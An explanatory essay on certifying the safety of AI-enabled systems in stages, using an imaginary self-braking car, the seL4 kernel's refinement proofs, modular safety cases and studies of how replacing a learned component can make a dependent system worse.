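# Certifying the safety of AI systems in stages, with stand-ins for unfinished components

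## What a stage of an unfinished AI system can be asked to show

Engineers rarely finish all the parts of a large system at the same time. While one team works on a missing part, the others put something simpler in its place so they can assemble and test the rest. Programmers have long done this with ordinary software. For example, a function that will eventually read a thermometer can return a fixed temperature for now, so that the rest of the program can run. The missing part is now often a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples, and it may be finished long after the other parts.

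A stage is a version of such a system with a definite set of finished parts and temporary ones, called stand-in components. Staged certification means establishing something about safety at every stage, and keeping as much of that evidence as possible when the trained network replaces its stand-in and whenever someone retrains it. How much of the evidence still applies depends on exactly what the engineers claimed at each stage.

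### The braking car

The example from here on is an imaginary car that brakes by itself for obstacles. A camera films the road. A neural network, the camera model, takes each image and outputs whether there is an obstacle in the lane and how far away it is. A short conventional program, the braking logic, uses that output and the car's speed to decide whether to brake. The team has everything except the camera model, for which it is still collecting images.

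Real cars do the same job with automatic emergency braking. It is now standard on almost all light vehicles, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article about the US road-safety regulator of that name. But CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the systems struggled at high speed and in low light in the regulator's tests of 2025 models.

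SMIRK, a pedestrian-braking system that runs only in a simulator, closely resembles the imaginary car. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives its main safety requirement, which is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The car can violate this by missing a pedestrian or by braking hard for nothing, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. They rated missing a pedestrian as more serious, but noted that the driver can still brake in that case and can do practically nothing about ghost braking. So a camera model or stand-in that reports an obstacle on the slightest evidence is not automatically the safe choice.

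### Terms

The camera model is a learned component, which means its behaviour comes from training on data. Nobody writes the rules it uses to tell a pedestrian from a signpost. A conventional component has a written specification, a precise statement of what it must do. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), training examples take the place of that specification for a learned component, and they are always incomplete because no team can collect data for every possible input.

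Verification means checking, by proof or by test, that something meets its specification. For the braking logic, this can be nearly exhaustive, because engineers can run the program on every combination of speed and distance, in small steps, and compare each decision with the one the specification requires. The National Academies distinguish verification from validation, which means checking whether the team built the right system. If the specification leaves out wet roads, braking logic that follows it exactly passes verification but fails validation.

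Any such result holds only under some conditions. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as weather, speed and place, in which its makers intend it to work. The National Academies give the example of a driver-assistance system for freeways in daytime and good weather. The evidence for that system's safety does not apply in fog or at night, because those conditions are outside its domain.

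*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of operation. A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and the reasoning that connects them. For example, the claim might be that a car stops in time for a pedestrian on a dry road, and the evidence might be a record of runs on a test track. The reasoning must then show why success on the track is a reason to expect success on the road, which is the step a sceptical reader will challenge first.

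Certification is the formal decision, by an authority or an accredited body, that a system meets the safety requirements for its use. For example, an aviation regulator must certify a new type of airliner before it may carry passengers. American cars are a partial exception because the manufacturer certifies that a vehicle complies with the federal standard, and may not sell a vehicle it cannot certify, as Land Line notes.

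### Four kinds of stand-in

The simplest stand-in for the camera model is a stub, which returns fixed or perfect outputs. One stub might always output a clear road. Another might copy the true position of each obstacle from a simulator. With either, engineers soon find out whether the parts work together, such as whether the distance arrives in metres or feet and whether the brakes respond quickly enough to the command. A perfect stub also shows the best performance the system could reach with any camera model. If the car fails to stop in time even with the exact distance, the fault lies in the braking logic or the brakes.

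In *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested how far that ceiling lies above real performance. They ran a motion planner, the program that chooses a vehicle's path, on recorded traffic scenes, once with the outputs of a real perception system and once with perfect ones, and counted the scenes in which the vehicle would hit something. Perfect inputs reproduced only 58% of the collisions that occurred with real ones. Wong and colleagues call this way of testing "overly optimistic". One reason is that a stub that never misses a pedestrian can't test whether the vehicle takes care where a pedestrian might be out of sight. With crude random noise, the test reproduced 93% of the collisions but added so many false ones that the overall match got worse. Of all the scenes with a collision in either condition, the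 share with a collision in both fell from about 53% to about 35%. Tests with perfect inputs may also become more optimistic as they get longer. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) found the clearest benefit of perfect information in long drives, where errors of perception and control can accumulate.

A reference component already does the job correctly, though perhaps slowly, expensively or only in one place. For the car, it could be a survey of a test track that lists the position of every obstacle, so that a lookup gives the right distance wherever the car is. Engineers can later run the trained model beside it and compare their outputs one by one, and in that sense the reference component serves as the model's specification. This is harder away from the track because, as the National Academies point out, it is unclear how to specify that an image contains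 a car.

Another risk of perfect inputs is that whatever engineers train or tune on them may come to depend on them. *Pictura* (2026) compares two driving agents trained in simulation at the same blind corner, with an oncoming vehicle out of view. The agent with only cameras stopped, then crept forward until the vehicle appeared. The agent with the full state of the scene accelerated through the intersection ahead of the vehicle, which may be reasonable with that information but reckless without it. *Pictura* predicts that a camera agent trained to copy the better-informed one will inherit this habit unless the teacher's access to information is restricted. Braking logic could fail in much the same way if engineers trimmed its safety margins while a stub supplied exact distances.

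Engineers can also leave the component undefined and set limits on its behavior. A contract states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if that assumption holds. When the contract is the stand-in, the analysis allows any output within the stated limits, including the worst one. The team might allow the reported distance to be wrong by some margin, then check whether the car still stops when every report is wrong by the full margin in the dangerous direction. The team learns from this how accurate the camera model has to be, without first paying for the training data.

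An earlier, weaker trained model is the only stand-in of the four that makes real mistakes, which are hard to invent. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) point out that detectors may report one object twice or err on a whole group of objects together. They trained a generator to imitate the errors of existing detectors, searched its plausible outputs for harmful ones, and so raised a planner's collision rate by up to 85%. An earlier model can also run in shadow mode, processing live images without any safety-relevant effect on the car. *CUBICS* (2026) is a framework that estimates from field data how a learned component performs in different situations. However, Hanselmann and colleagues describe a network's errors as specific to its architecture and weights, so the next camera model may make fewer mistakes overall and still make some that the old one never made.

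### Three claims about safety

If a team gets good results with a stand-in in place and says it has shown the car to be safe, it could mean any of the following.

- The stage claim: this version of the car, stand-in included, is safe to run under the present conditions.
- The conditional claim: the finished car will be safe if the camera model meets its contract.
- The final claim: the finished car is safe in its operational design domain.

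Suppose the team drives the car at low speed on a closed track, with a stub that reports exact distances and an engineer's hand on an emergency switch, and the car stops in front of a foam dummy every time. This is good evidence for the stage claim, but much of the safety comes from the fence and the switch, which won't be there on a public road. The same runs are very weak evidence for the conditional claim, because the contract allows outputs that the stub never produced. Even a thousand stops with exact distances don't show what the car does when the reported distance is slightly too long.

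Establishing the conditional claim requires an analysis of everything the contract allows, and that analysis can succeed even if the present stage is dangerous to run. If the stand-in is last year's camera model and it breaks the contract, the conditional claim is still true, but the car may hit someone. A contract that required an error-free camera model would make the claim easy to establish but useless, since the National Academies judge that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect. The contract has to be loose enough for a real network to meet and strict enough that the rest of the car can handle the errors it allows, and such a contract may not exist for a given set of brakes.

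To get from there to the final claim, the team has to show that the trained model meets the contract and that the contract's assumptions hold on the road. A high test score is not enough to show this. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) describes perception outputs, found by deliberate search in a driving simulator, that score well on common detection measures but still cause the vehicle to break driving rules. If the contract required only a high average score, a camera model could satisfy it and the car could still crash, which would make the conditional claim false.

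Others have reached the same conclusion about larger systems. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that strong benchmark results for one model do not establish that the whole system behaves correctly or fails safely, and that even a formal proof about a network is useful in practice only when engineers connect it to the wider system's requirements. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) similarly argues that, for AI agents that work through tasks in many steps, component tests and contract tests remain valid within their scope, but none of them alone supports a claim about a complete run.

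### Why certify in stages

One motive is to avoid repeating work. Borg and colleagues deliberately limited SMIRK's operational design domain to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. They followed AMLAS, a procedure from the University of York for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. Even so, the safety case for that one component contained 34 separate items of evidence and argument, and came out of a two-year project with several organisations. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) notes that AMLAS treats safety arguments as meaningful only within the wider system and its operating context, so a team can't save effort by assessing the network alone. Few developers could repeat all of this for every new version, which makes evidence that stays valid when the network changes valuable.

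Staged work can also reveal faults while they are still easy to correct. Car makers make engineering decisions years before a vehicle goes on sale. This was among the regulator's concerns when it proposed, in November 2026, to move the deadline for its stricter braking standard from 2029 to 2031. Land Line reports that it was no longer certain that the fleet could comply in time. A team that learns early that its brakes need a better camera model than anyone can train still has time to change the brakes or lower the speed at which it offers the function, though staged work would not by itself make cameras better in the dark.

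Retraining is the most pressing reason. The National Academies expect systems on open roads to keep encountering things that were absent from their training data, and they require continual data collection and retraining. Classical safety cases are written for a design that stays fixed after approval, so they fit this badly. Lee and colleagues add that a model from an external supplier may change outside the system owner's control. Zheng and colleagues propose that a replacement component should need only local re-checking if it meets the same contract as its predecessor, though they present this as a research goal, not settled practice.

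The conditional claim makes the proposal plausible. It refers to the contract, not to any particular network, so it still holds if the team retrains the camera model and changes nothing else in the car. The team does have to check the new model against the contract and recheck that the contract's assumptions about the road hold.

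## How conventional software is verified and certified in stages

With conventional software, engineers can sometimes prove that replacing a component breaks nothing. The usual method is stepwise refinement. Engineers first write an abstract specification, which states what the program must do but not how, then a more detailed design, and finally the code. They prove that each new version does nothing the previous one forbids.

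### A small refinement

Suppose the team refines the braking logic of the imaginary car. The specification has three rules:

- If the car would reach the obstacle in less than 2 seconds at its present speed, it must brake.
- If it would take more than 4 seconds, it must not brake.
- In between, it may do either.

At 20 metres per second, the car must brake for anything closer than 40 metres and must not brake for anything beyond 80 metres. The designers are free to choose whether it brakes for anything between those distances.

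They make the car brake exactly when it would reach the obstacle in less than 3 seconds. They can prove that this refines the specification by checking each rule. An obstacle less than 2 seconds away is also less than 3 seconds away, so the car brakes, as the first rule requires. An obstacle more than 4 seconds away is not less than 3 seconds away, so the car doesn't brake, as the second rule requires. The third rule allows anything, so the car can't violate it.

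Now a programmer writes code that divides the distance by the speed and brakes if the result is below 3. This agrees with the design at every speed except zero, where the program divides by zero and may crash. An attempt to prove that the code refines the design will fail on this case, even if no test included a stationary car. If the programmer instead multiplies the speed by 3 and compares the result with the distance, the proof succeeds as long as the numbers fit the computer's number format.

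Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, define refinement in terms of sets. Take a starting state s and a sequence of steps a, and write exec(A, s, a) for the set of observable states that program A could reach. Then program C refines program A if, for every s and every a,

exec(C, s, a) ⊆ exec(A, s, a).

So C may have fewer possible results than A, but no new ones. Therefore, if the code refines the design and the design refines the specification, the code also refines the specification, so the team can prove the two steps separately. If every result the specification allows is safe, every result of the code is safe too.

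### The seL4 kernel

Murray and colleagues write about seL4, an operating-system kernel that a team in Australia verified in this way. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the computer. An earlier paper, also titled *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009), describes the original proof. The kernel had only 8,700 lines of code in the C programming language and 600 lines of assembly code, which controls the processor directly.

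The team described the kernel at three levels. The first, the abstract specification, defines the effect of every request a program can make. For scheduling, the choice of what runs next, it allows the kernel to pick any task that is ready or to leave the processor idle. The second level, a prototype in the programming language Haskell, runs the highest-priority tasks first and has tasks of equal priority take turns. The third level, the C code, does the same thing faster, with more complex data structures.

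The Haskell prototype served as a reference component. The team connected it to a simulator of the hardware and ran ordinary programs on it. A tool also translated it into the language of Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and this translation became the detailed specification for the C code. Haskell was unsuitable for the final kernel because it needs supporting software much bigger than the kernel itself and manages memory in a way that doesn't suit systems with strict timing. So the programmers rewrote the kernel by hand in C, which took about two person-months.

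The kernel took 2.2 person-years to develop, including the prototype, while another team had needed about six for a comparable kernel. Klein and colleagues conclude that writing the prototype in Haskell first saved money, and they recommend doing so even to teams that don't plan to formally verify their software.

The team still had to prove that the prototype refined the abstract specification. This proof led to some 300 changes in that specification and 200 in the detailed one. About half of these fixed bugs in the algorithms or the design, and the rest made the proof easier. By the time the team began the second proof, from the detailed specification to the C code, student projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the code. The second proof uncovered another 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or forgotten updates. None was a flaw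 in the underlying algorithm, because the team had already removed those during the first proof, while working with the specifications, which it found easier to reason about.

The proofs took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into general tools and libraries. Of the rest, the first step took eight and the second about three. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take six person-years. An attempt at UCLA in the late 1970s, also based on refinement, had completed only 20% of its proofs in five person-years.

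The team proved more than 150 invariants, which are statements that must hold before and after every kernel operation, and this work made up 80% of the effort in the first step. One invariant is that no two objects in the kernel's memory overlap. Proving them took so much work because even code that has nothing to do with an object could accidentally overwrite it, so the team had to check the whole kernel.

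### What later changes cost

The invariants also explain why the cost of re-verification does not simply follow the number of changed lines. Klein and colleagues report four kinds of change:

| Change | Size of the change | Cost of repairing the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisations | Small | Low, and roughly proportional to the size of the change |
| A request that combines several existing ones | One day to design and write | Less than one person-week |
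| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Altered about 12% of the Haskell code and added another 37% | 1.5 to 2 person-years, about 32% of the earlier verification effort |
| Reply capabilities, which are single-use permissions to answer a message | Less than 5% of the code | About one person-year, 17% of the original proof effort |

Reply capabilities were a small addition, but the kernel creates and deletes them on the fly, and the existing proofs relied on tight restrictions on when it could create or delete any capability. Some conditions the team now needed turned out to be false, so it had to change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

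The team nevertheless kept the proofs up to date. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report that they had maintained the verified kernel for almost a decade and that its proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines. Whenever a programmer submits a change, an automatic check reruns all the proofs and identifies the parts that need repair. Automation may also reduce the work of making these repairs. *PROMISE* (2026) tests language models on writing proofs for 223 theorems from seL4, which it uses partly because seL4's proofs have to remain valid while the code changes.

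### What the proof leaves out

The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, which turns C into instructions for the processor, was correct. The team later removed this assumption for some types of processor by checking the compiled program against the C code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions. The hardware must work, about 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) must be correct, and about 1,200 lines of start-up code must leave the kernel in a correct initial state. Devices with direct access to memory must also not overwrite the kernel. Someone who adds such a device can therefore invalidate the guarantee without changing the kernel, unless they also verify the software that controls it.

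Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the proof also does not establish that the specification describes what users want. The team still has to validate the specification, although for seL4 this is easier than reviewing the program, because the abstract specification is much shorter than the C code and uses simpler concepts.

### Properties that refinement can lose

Some properties, such as integrity, concern one run of a program at a time. Integrity means that no program may change data it has no permission to change. The seL4 team proved integrity for the abstract specification in 7.4 person-months. Refinement preserves integrity, so the result also applied to the C code. The team estimated that a direct proof for the C code would have taken about ten times the effort.

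Confidentiality is different because checking whether a program leaks a secret requires comparing two runs that differ only in the secret, to see whether an outsider could tell them apart. In the 2014 report, Klein and colleagues give the example of a specification that lets a program set a public variable to either 0 or 1. The program sets it to 0 if a secret bit is on and to 1 if the bit is off. The specification allows both values, so the program is a valid refinement, but anyone who reads the public variable learns the secret.

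The braking car could lose a property in the same way. At 20 metres per second, its specification lets the car either brake or not brake at distances between 40 and 80 metres. Code that brakes at 75 metres on weekdays and at 45 metres on weekends would satisfy all three rules. If the team also wanted the car to behave the same way every day, proving that the code refines those rules would not reveal the problem.

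To solve this, the seL4 team rewrote the abstract specification so that any choice a program could observe had only one possible outcome, and then repaired the existing proofs, which took 18.5 person-months. The whole confidentiality result took 40.7 person-months, more than five times as much as integrity. Murray and colleagues still exclude timing leaks, where a program infers a secret from how long an operation takes. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes work towards proofs that cover timing and towards verifying a version for multicore processors. Before relying on a proof from an earlier stage, a team needs to know that refinement preserves the property it cares about.

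### Safety cases in modules

A whole aircraft or car is far too large for a proof like seL4's. Its safety case also includes tests, reviews and expert judgement, so the team needs another way to keep the parts of the safety case that a change doesn't affect. Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, proposed dividing the safety case into modules. Each module has its own claims, arguments and evidence, and the conditions under which they hold. Its interface lists what the module establishes and what it needs from other modules.

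For the braking car, one module might be an argument that the car stops in time if the reported distance is wrong by at most one metre. Another might be an argument that the camera model is that accurate in daylight. The second module supports the first's assumption about accuracy, but Kelly also requires the modules' conditions to be consistent. If the first module is about driving at night, the two together do not show that the car stops in time, by day or by night.

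The UK's Ministry of Defence paid the Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium of BAE Systems and four other aerospace companies, to try the idea on a real aircraft. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues report the results from about 2007 in *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification*. The companies had found that the cost of recertifying an aircraft system after any non-trivial change depended on the size and complexity of the system. For many changes, it approached or exceeded the cost of the first certification. The group wanted the cost to depend on the size of the change instead.

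The group built a modular safety case for the software of the aircraft's mission computer while the aircraft project produced a conventional one. For each software component, the group recorded the component's guarantees and dependencies, which together form a contract like the one for the camera model. It then matched each dependency with another component's guarantee.

If the braking module cites a particular claim in the camera module, a new camera argument means editing the braking module too. To avoid this, the group put a separate piece of argument between the two modules, called a safety case contract, which explains why one module's claim meets the other's need. The team can then change the camera argument by revising only the camera module and the contract, as long as the camera module still supports the claim that the braking module needs.

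The trial also showed that much of the work comes before any saving. The group recommends listing the likely changes over the system's life, such as new requirements from the air force or obsolete hardware, and drawing the module boundaries so that each change affects as few modules as possible. An unpredicted change may still affect several modules. Someone also has to find every dependency. The group did this by hand, which it considered adequate for the assurance it needed for its argument, but it advises a more formal search for higher-risk systems. For small systems, the approach may never be worth the extra effort.

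Fenn and colleagues conclude that modular certification is feasible for the type of computer they studied. They don't report that it made later changes cheaper, because the method for recertifying only the affected modules was still under development.

### Why parts are hard to certify separately

Dividing a safety argument into modules doesn't remove the need to examine the whole system. *Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001) explains why, using the tyres of Concorde, the supersonic airliner. In normal operation, a tyre affects the aircraft through its contact with the wheel and the runway, and through the heat it gives off after the wheels retract. Engineers can list requirements for all of these effects. But a tyre that disintegrates can also puncture a fuel tank in the wing, which no description of the normal connection between tyre and aircraft would include. The danger might not exist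 on an aircraft with a different layout, so the only way to find out is to examine the tyre as part of the particular aircraft.

According to Rushby, certification goes beyond verification because it must also show that a system can't go badly wrong when one of its parts has already failed. He concludes that certifying a part without regard to where it will be used is infeasible in general. For software, he proposes the narrower approach of assessing each program for its role in a given aircraft, with explicit assumptions about the other programs, including how they behave after a failure.

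In slides with the same title, Rushby (2002) distinguishes three ways one program's failure can endanger another. His example is a jet engine's controller and the thrust reverser, which redirects the engine's thrust to slow the aircraft after landing.

- The reverser's software may rely on data from the engine controller and act dangerously when the data are wrong.
- The engine controller may use up memory or communication capacity that the reverser's software needs.
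- The engine itself may go out of control, in which case the reverser's software may be unable to keep the reverser safe, however well it works.

Partitioning deals with the second danger. The computer or its communication network prevents a faulty program from accessing another program's memory or taking its processing time. This protection has to come from outside the faulty program, which can't be relied on to stay within its limits.

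To address the first danger, contracts must also cover failure. In the car, the camera model's normal guarantee might be that its distance is within one metre of the truth, and its fallback guarantee might be a clear signal that no distance is available. The braking logic would need a safe response to that signal, such as slowing down. Rushby adds that one failure must not set off a chain of worse ones, as would happen if slowing down caused the camera model to report false distances. He therefore ranks faults and guarantees by severity and requires that a fault at one level never push another component below that level.

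Such arguments can be circular. If the reverser works provided that the engine controller works, and the engine controller works provided that the reverser does, it doesn't follow that either works. A sound version shows that each program behaves correctly at the next moment if the other has behaved correctly up to now. If both start correctly, neither can be the first to fail. Rushby used a theorem prover to check a rule of this kind.

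Programs can also affect each other through the machine they control, which engineers call the plant. When the imaginary car brakes hard, its nose dips and the camera films more of the road surface. The braking logic has changed the camera model's input without sending it any data. Partitioning can't prevent this. Rushby's *Compositional Certification* cites the Ariane 5 rocket, which differed from its predecessor, Ariane 4, as an example of a failure that involved the plant. He argues that an interface must also include assumptions about the plant.

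Graydon and Bate write in *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts* that no list of assumptions is certain to be complete. Their example is software that estimates the fuel level in a heavy vehicle. A wrong estimate is harmless in itself, but it may mislead the driver into running out of fuel, and some large vehicles are hard to control without engine power. A supplier who writes the estimator for unknown customers can only guess which guarantees will matter for safety. So even if a new vehicle meets every written assumption, its makers still need to analyse the estimator in that vehicle. They also have to repeat its tests if they compile the same code for a different processor, because the vehicle runs the compiled program.

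### The premises of the method

Verifying and certifying conventional software in stages depends on five assumptions, most of which are harder to satisfy when the missing component is a trained network.

1. A specification exists first. The seL4 programmers had a detailed description of the kernel's behaviour before they wrote the C code, so they could compare the two.
2. Replacement is refinement. The new component does nothing that the specification of the old one forbids, and the safety property is one that refinement preserves.
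3. Modules are isolated. They affect each other only in ways that the engineers have identified, even after a failure and even through the plant.
4. Small changes have small effects. An edit to a few lines reopens few proofs and few modules of the safety case. Reply capabilities were an exception even in a kernel as small as seL4.
5. Coverage of the code means something. Coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that its tests have run. A programmer usually writes a branch to handle a particular case, so a branch that no test has reached points to a case that nobody has tried. Full coverage is still much weaker than proof: a single test at 20 metres per second runs the faulty division in the braking code, but only a test at zero exposes the fault.

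## Where the comparison with conventional software fails

An assumption that works for conventional software can fail in principle for a trained network, meaning that no amount of effort would make it true. It can also fail by degree, meaning that it holds for most inputs or most systems but not all, or it can still hold but take much more effort to satisfy. A team can plan for extra effort and can often design around a known error rate, but if an assumption fails in principle, the team needs a different kind of argument.

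### Specification

The braking logic of the imaginary car has three rules that anyone can read and check. Nobody has written comparable rules for the camera model. A pedestrian can be a child in a raincoat or a man half hidden by a van, and each looks different as the distance and light change. If someone could write the rules, the team could program them instead of training a model. Sculley, Holt and colleagues make the general point in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that engineers need machine learning in exactly those cases where they can't express the desired behaviour as program logic without relying on external data.

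Teams can still specify much of what a network must do. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, describes a network that finds airport signs in images from a taxiing aircraft. It must recognise any sign between 10 and 30 pixels high in clear visibility, process an image within 100 milliseconds and detect more than 95% of the signs. Engineers can test these requirements only if they already know which images contain a sign. The requirements refer to the American standard for airport signs, which describes physical objects, not patterns of pixels.

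Dmitriev and colleagues therefore treated the training images as part of the requirements and reviewed them as they would a written specification. When the network did worse than expected in tests, they traced some of the failures to imprecise outlines around the signs in their simulated images, an error they had not caught in review. In conventional terms, they found a mistake in the specification by testing the component.

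Correct training examples can also fit more than one rule. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. If every bear in the training images stands in snow, those images fit the rule "snow" as well as the rule "bear". More images would rule out this mistake, but no finite set rules out every such mistake. Safety then depends on the assumption that the network will respond to an input between two training examples with an answer between theirs. The National Academies consider this hard to ensure for some algorithms.

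A missing specification also breaks the link between requirements and code. Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, engineers must trace each piece of the most critical code back to a requirement. Code without a requirement counts as a fault even if it works. Nobody can trace a single weight, one of the numbers in a network set by training, back to a requirement. Zietsman quotes a report for the European aviation regulator that calls the link between requirements and implementation in such systems "statistical rather than deterministic".

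The assumption fails in principle for perception, but it holds for networks that compute functions people can define exactly. If the team trained a network to replace the braking logic, the three rules would apply to it unchanged. A network that replaces a lookup table has the table as its specification. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes new abilities, including multi-digit multiplication, directly into the weights of small language models. Arithmetic determines the right answer to every multiplication problem, so engineers can check as many as they like.

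### Replacement

Refinement requires that a new component do nothing its specification forbids. Training usually aims at a low average error, a much weaker condition. Suppose the old camera model misses 10 of 1,000 pedestrians in a test and the new one misses 6. The new model is better on average, but if 4 of those 6 are people the old model detected, the car may now hit four people for whom it used to stop. For the new model to be a safe replacement in every case, its 6 misses would all have to be among the old 10.

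A higher overall score can hide a decline in one aspect of safety. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, improved the vision of three driving systems by training them to imitate the internal representations of large pretrained vision models. On a benchmark of difficult scenes, the overall score of one system, TransFuser, rose from 27.6 to 31.7, but its score for avoiding at-fault collisions in the benchmark's second stage fell from 82.6 to 81.2. The fall is small and may be due to chance, but a team that looked only at the overall score wouldn't know to investigate it.

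The problem is worst when the stand-in was a perfect stub. Hanselmann and colleagues note that most research on learned planners gives the planner the true positions of everything in the scene. The team should therefore compare the new model with the contract, not the stub.

The contract can't simply specify an average, either. At ten images per second, a network that detects 95% of the signs in view misses one every two seconds on average. If the misses are scattered, the rest of the system can combine several images and lose almost nothing. If the misses all involve the same faded sign, the aircraft may pass it without ever detecting it. Both cases satisfy the 95% requirement, so a proof about the rest of the system also needs a limit on each output, or on how many wrong outputs can occur in a row.

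A trained model may still meet such a limit nearly all the time, and the team can estimate how often. But a proof that assumes the contract always holds applies only when it does.

### Isolation

Conventional modules can affect each other in unexpected ways, as the Concorde tyre did. Learned components add another way, which Sculley and colleagues call entanglement and summarise as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

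Training sets how much a network relies on each clue, based on how all the clues behave together in the data. Suppose a camera model estimates a pedestrian's distance from their apparent height and from how low their feet are in the image. Engineers fit a sharper lens, which makes apparent height easier to measure, and retrain the model. It now relies more on height and less on foot position, so it may place children too far away because they look small, although nobody meant to change how it handles children. According to Sculley and colleagues, the same can happen when engineers change the learning settings, the choice of training data or when training stops.

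Entanglement also occurs between components. Suppose a camera model always reports distances two metres too short, and engineers train a second network on its outputs to decide when to brake. The second network learns to allow for the error. If another team then corrects the camera model without telling anyone, the car brakes two metres too late. Partitioning doesn't prevent this, because the change reaches the second network through the output that the camera model is supposed to send.

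Sculley and colleagues also warn of "undeclared consumers", which are other programs that use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. The owners can't retest these programs or warn the people who run them. When models are chained so that each corrects the output of the one before, improving any one of them can make the whole chain worse. Sculley and colleagues wrote as Google engineers about maintaining such systems, and they report no experiments.

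#### Improvements that make the system worse

In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment to look for self-defeating improvements, in which engineers replace one model with a better one and a model that depends on it gets worse, even after retraining.

Their system detects cars and pedestrians with two cameras side by side. A first network estimates the disparity of each point, which is how far the point shifts between the left image and the right. A fixed formula converts this into depth:

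depth = C / disparity,

where C depends on the cameras. Further networks use the result to detect cars and pedestrians.

Under this formula, the same error in disparity changes the depth far more for a distant object than for a near one. If C is 400, a disparity of 40 pixels means a depth of 10 metres, and an error of one pixel changes this by about 24 centimetres. A disparity of 8 pixels means 50 metres, and the same error changes it by more than 5 metres. Training a network to minimise errors in depth therefore puts most weight on distant objects, while training it to minimise errors in disparity puts more weight on near ones.

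Wu and colleagues trained one network of each kind and measured quality by disparity error. The second network had the lower average error, 1.21 against 1.28. They then retrained two designs of detector on the outputs of each network. The table gives the detectors' 3D average precision, where higher is better. The last column shows the result with the true disparities.

| Detector | First network | Improved network | True disparities |
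|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Three of the four detectors got worse. The fourth stayed about the same, but it also got worse when Wu and colleagues scored it on positions seen from above. The losses for cars were only about one point, but the Point-RCNN pedestrian detector lost almost seven. Perfect disparities would have helped every detector a great deal, so better input does help eventually, though not every improvement along the way does.

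The results for cars and pedestrians had different causes. The improved network had a lower average error, but beyond 20 metres, where most cars in the data were, its error rose from about 1.1 to about 1.2. Within 20 metres, its error fell from 1.32 to about 1.2.

The pedestrian test counted only people within 20 metres, where the improved network was more accurate. But the detectors had trained on pedestrians at all distances, and the distant ones now looked noisier, which probably made it harder to learn the shape of a person. When Wu and colleagues removed distant pedestrians from the training data, both detectors scored higher with the improved network than with the first. Point-RCNN's score rose from 30.53 to 34.20, and Frustum PointNet's from 44.10 to 46.14.

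To explain such cases, Wu and colleagues split the error of the dependent model, beyond the unavoidable minimum, into three parts:

excess error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error.

The upstream error is the error that even the best possible dependent model would make, because its input lacks the information it needs. The upstream error probably rose for the cars. The approximation error arises when the dependent model is too simple to use the information, and the estimation error arises when it has too little data to learn how. One of these two errors probably rose for the pedestrians. If an improvement makes the dependent model worse, at least one of the three parts must have increased.

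A system with two upstream models can also get worse when one of them is corrected, because their errors may have been cancelling out. Suppose the car averages two distance estimates, one always two metres too long and the other always two metres too short. The average is exactly right, but if engineers correct one estimate, it will be wrong by a metre. Wu and colleagues construct a similar case, with models that sort points into two classes, in which even retraining the dependent model doesn't fix the problem.

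#### How common the problem is

Others have since found similar effects in systems built from language models. Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, divided medical diagnosis into ordering tests, interpreting the results and naming the disease. They used records of 2,400 real patients with one of four abdominal conditions. On half of the records (after setting aside 20 for preparation), they compared eight language models and chose the best for each task. On the other half, they ran the three chosen models together. This system diagnosed 67.7% of patients correctly, while another combination of models, chosen differently, reached 77.4%. The model chosen for diagnosis had scored about 78% on the first half of the records, when it did all three tasks alone.

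Part of the trouble was how they chose the components. They picked the model for ordering tests by how many recommended kinds of test it covered per test ordered, but across all the systems this measure had no significant relation to correct diagnosis. A component can score best on a measure that doesn't matter to the system, as also happened with the disparities and the distant cars.

Adding components can also make a system worse. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five optional parts around a question-answering language model. The ability to use tools helped most. In the first set of runs, every combination that added other parts to tool use scored lower than tool use alone, with average losses of 26% to 33%. In repeated runs, all six additions tested lowered the average score, and four of the losses remained statistically significant after correction for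 multiple comparisons. The model was small by current standards, and a stronger one might do better with the extra parts.

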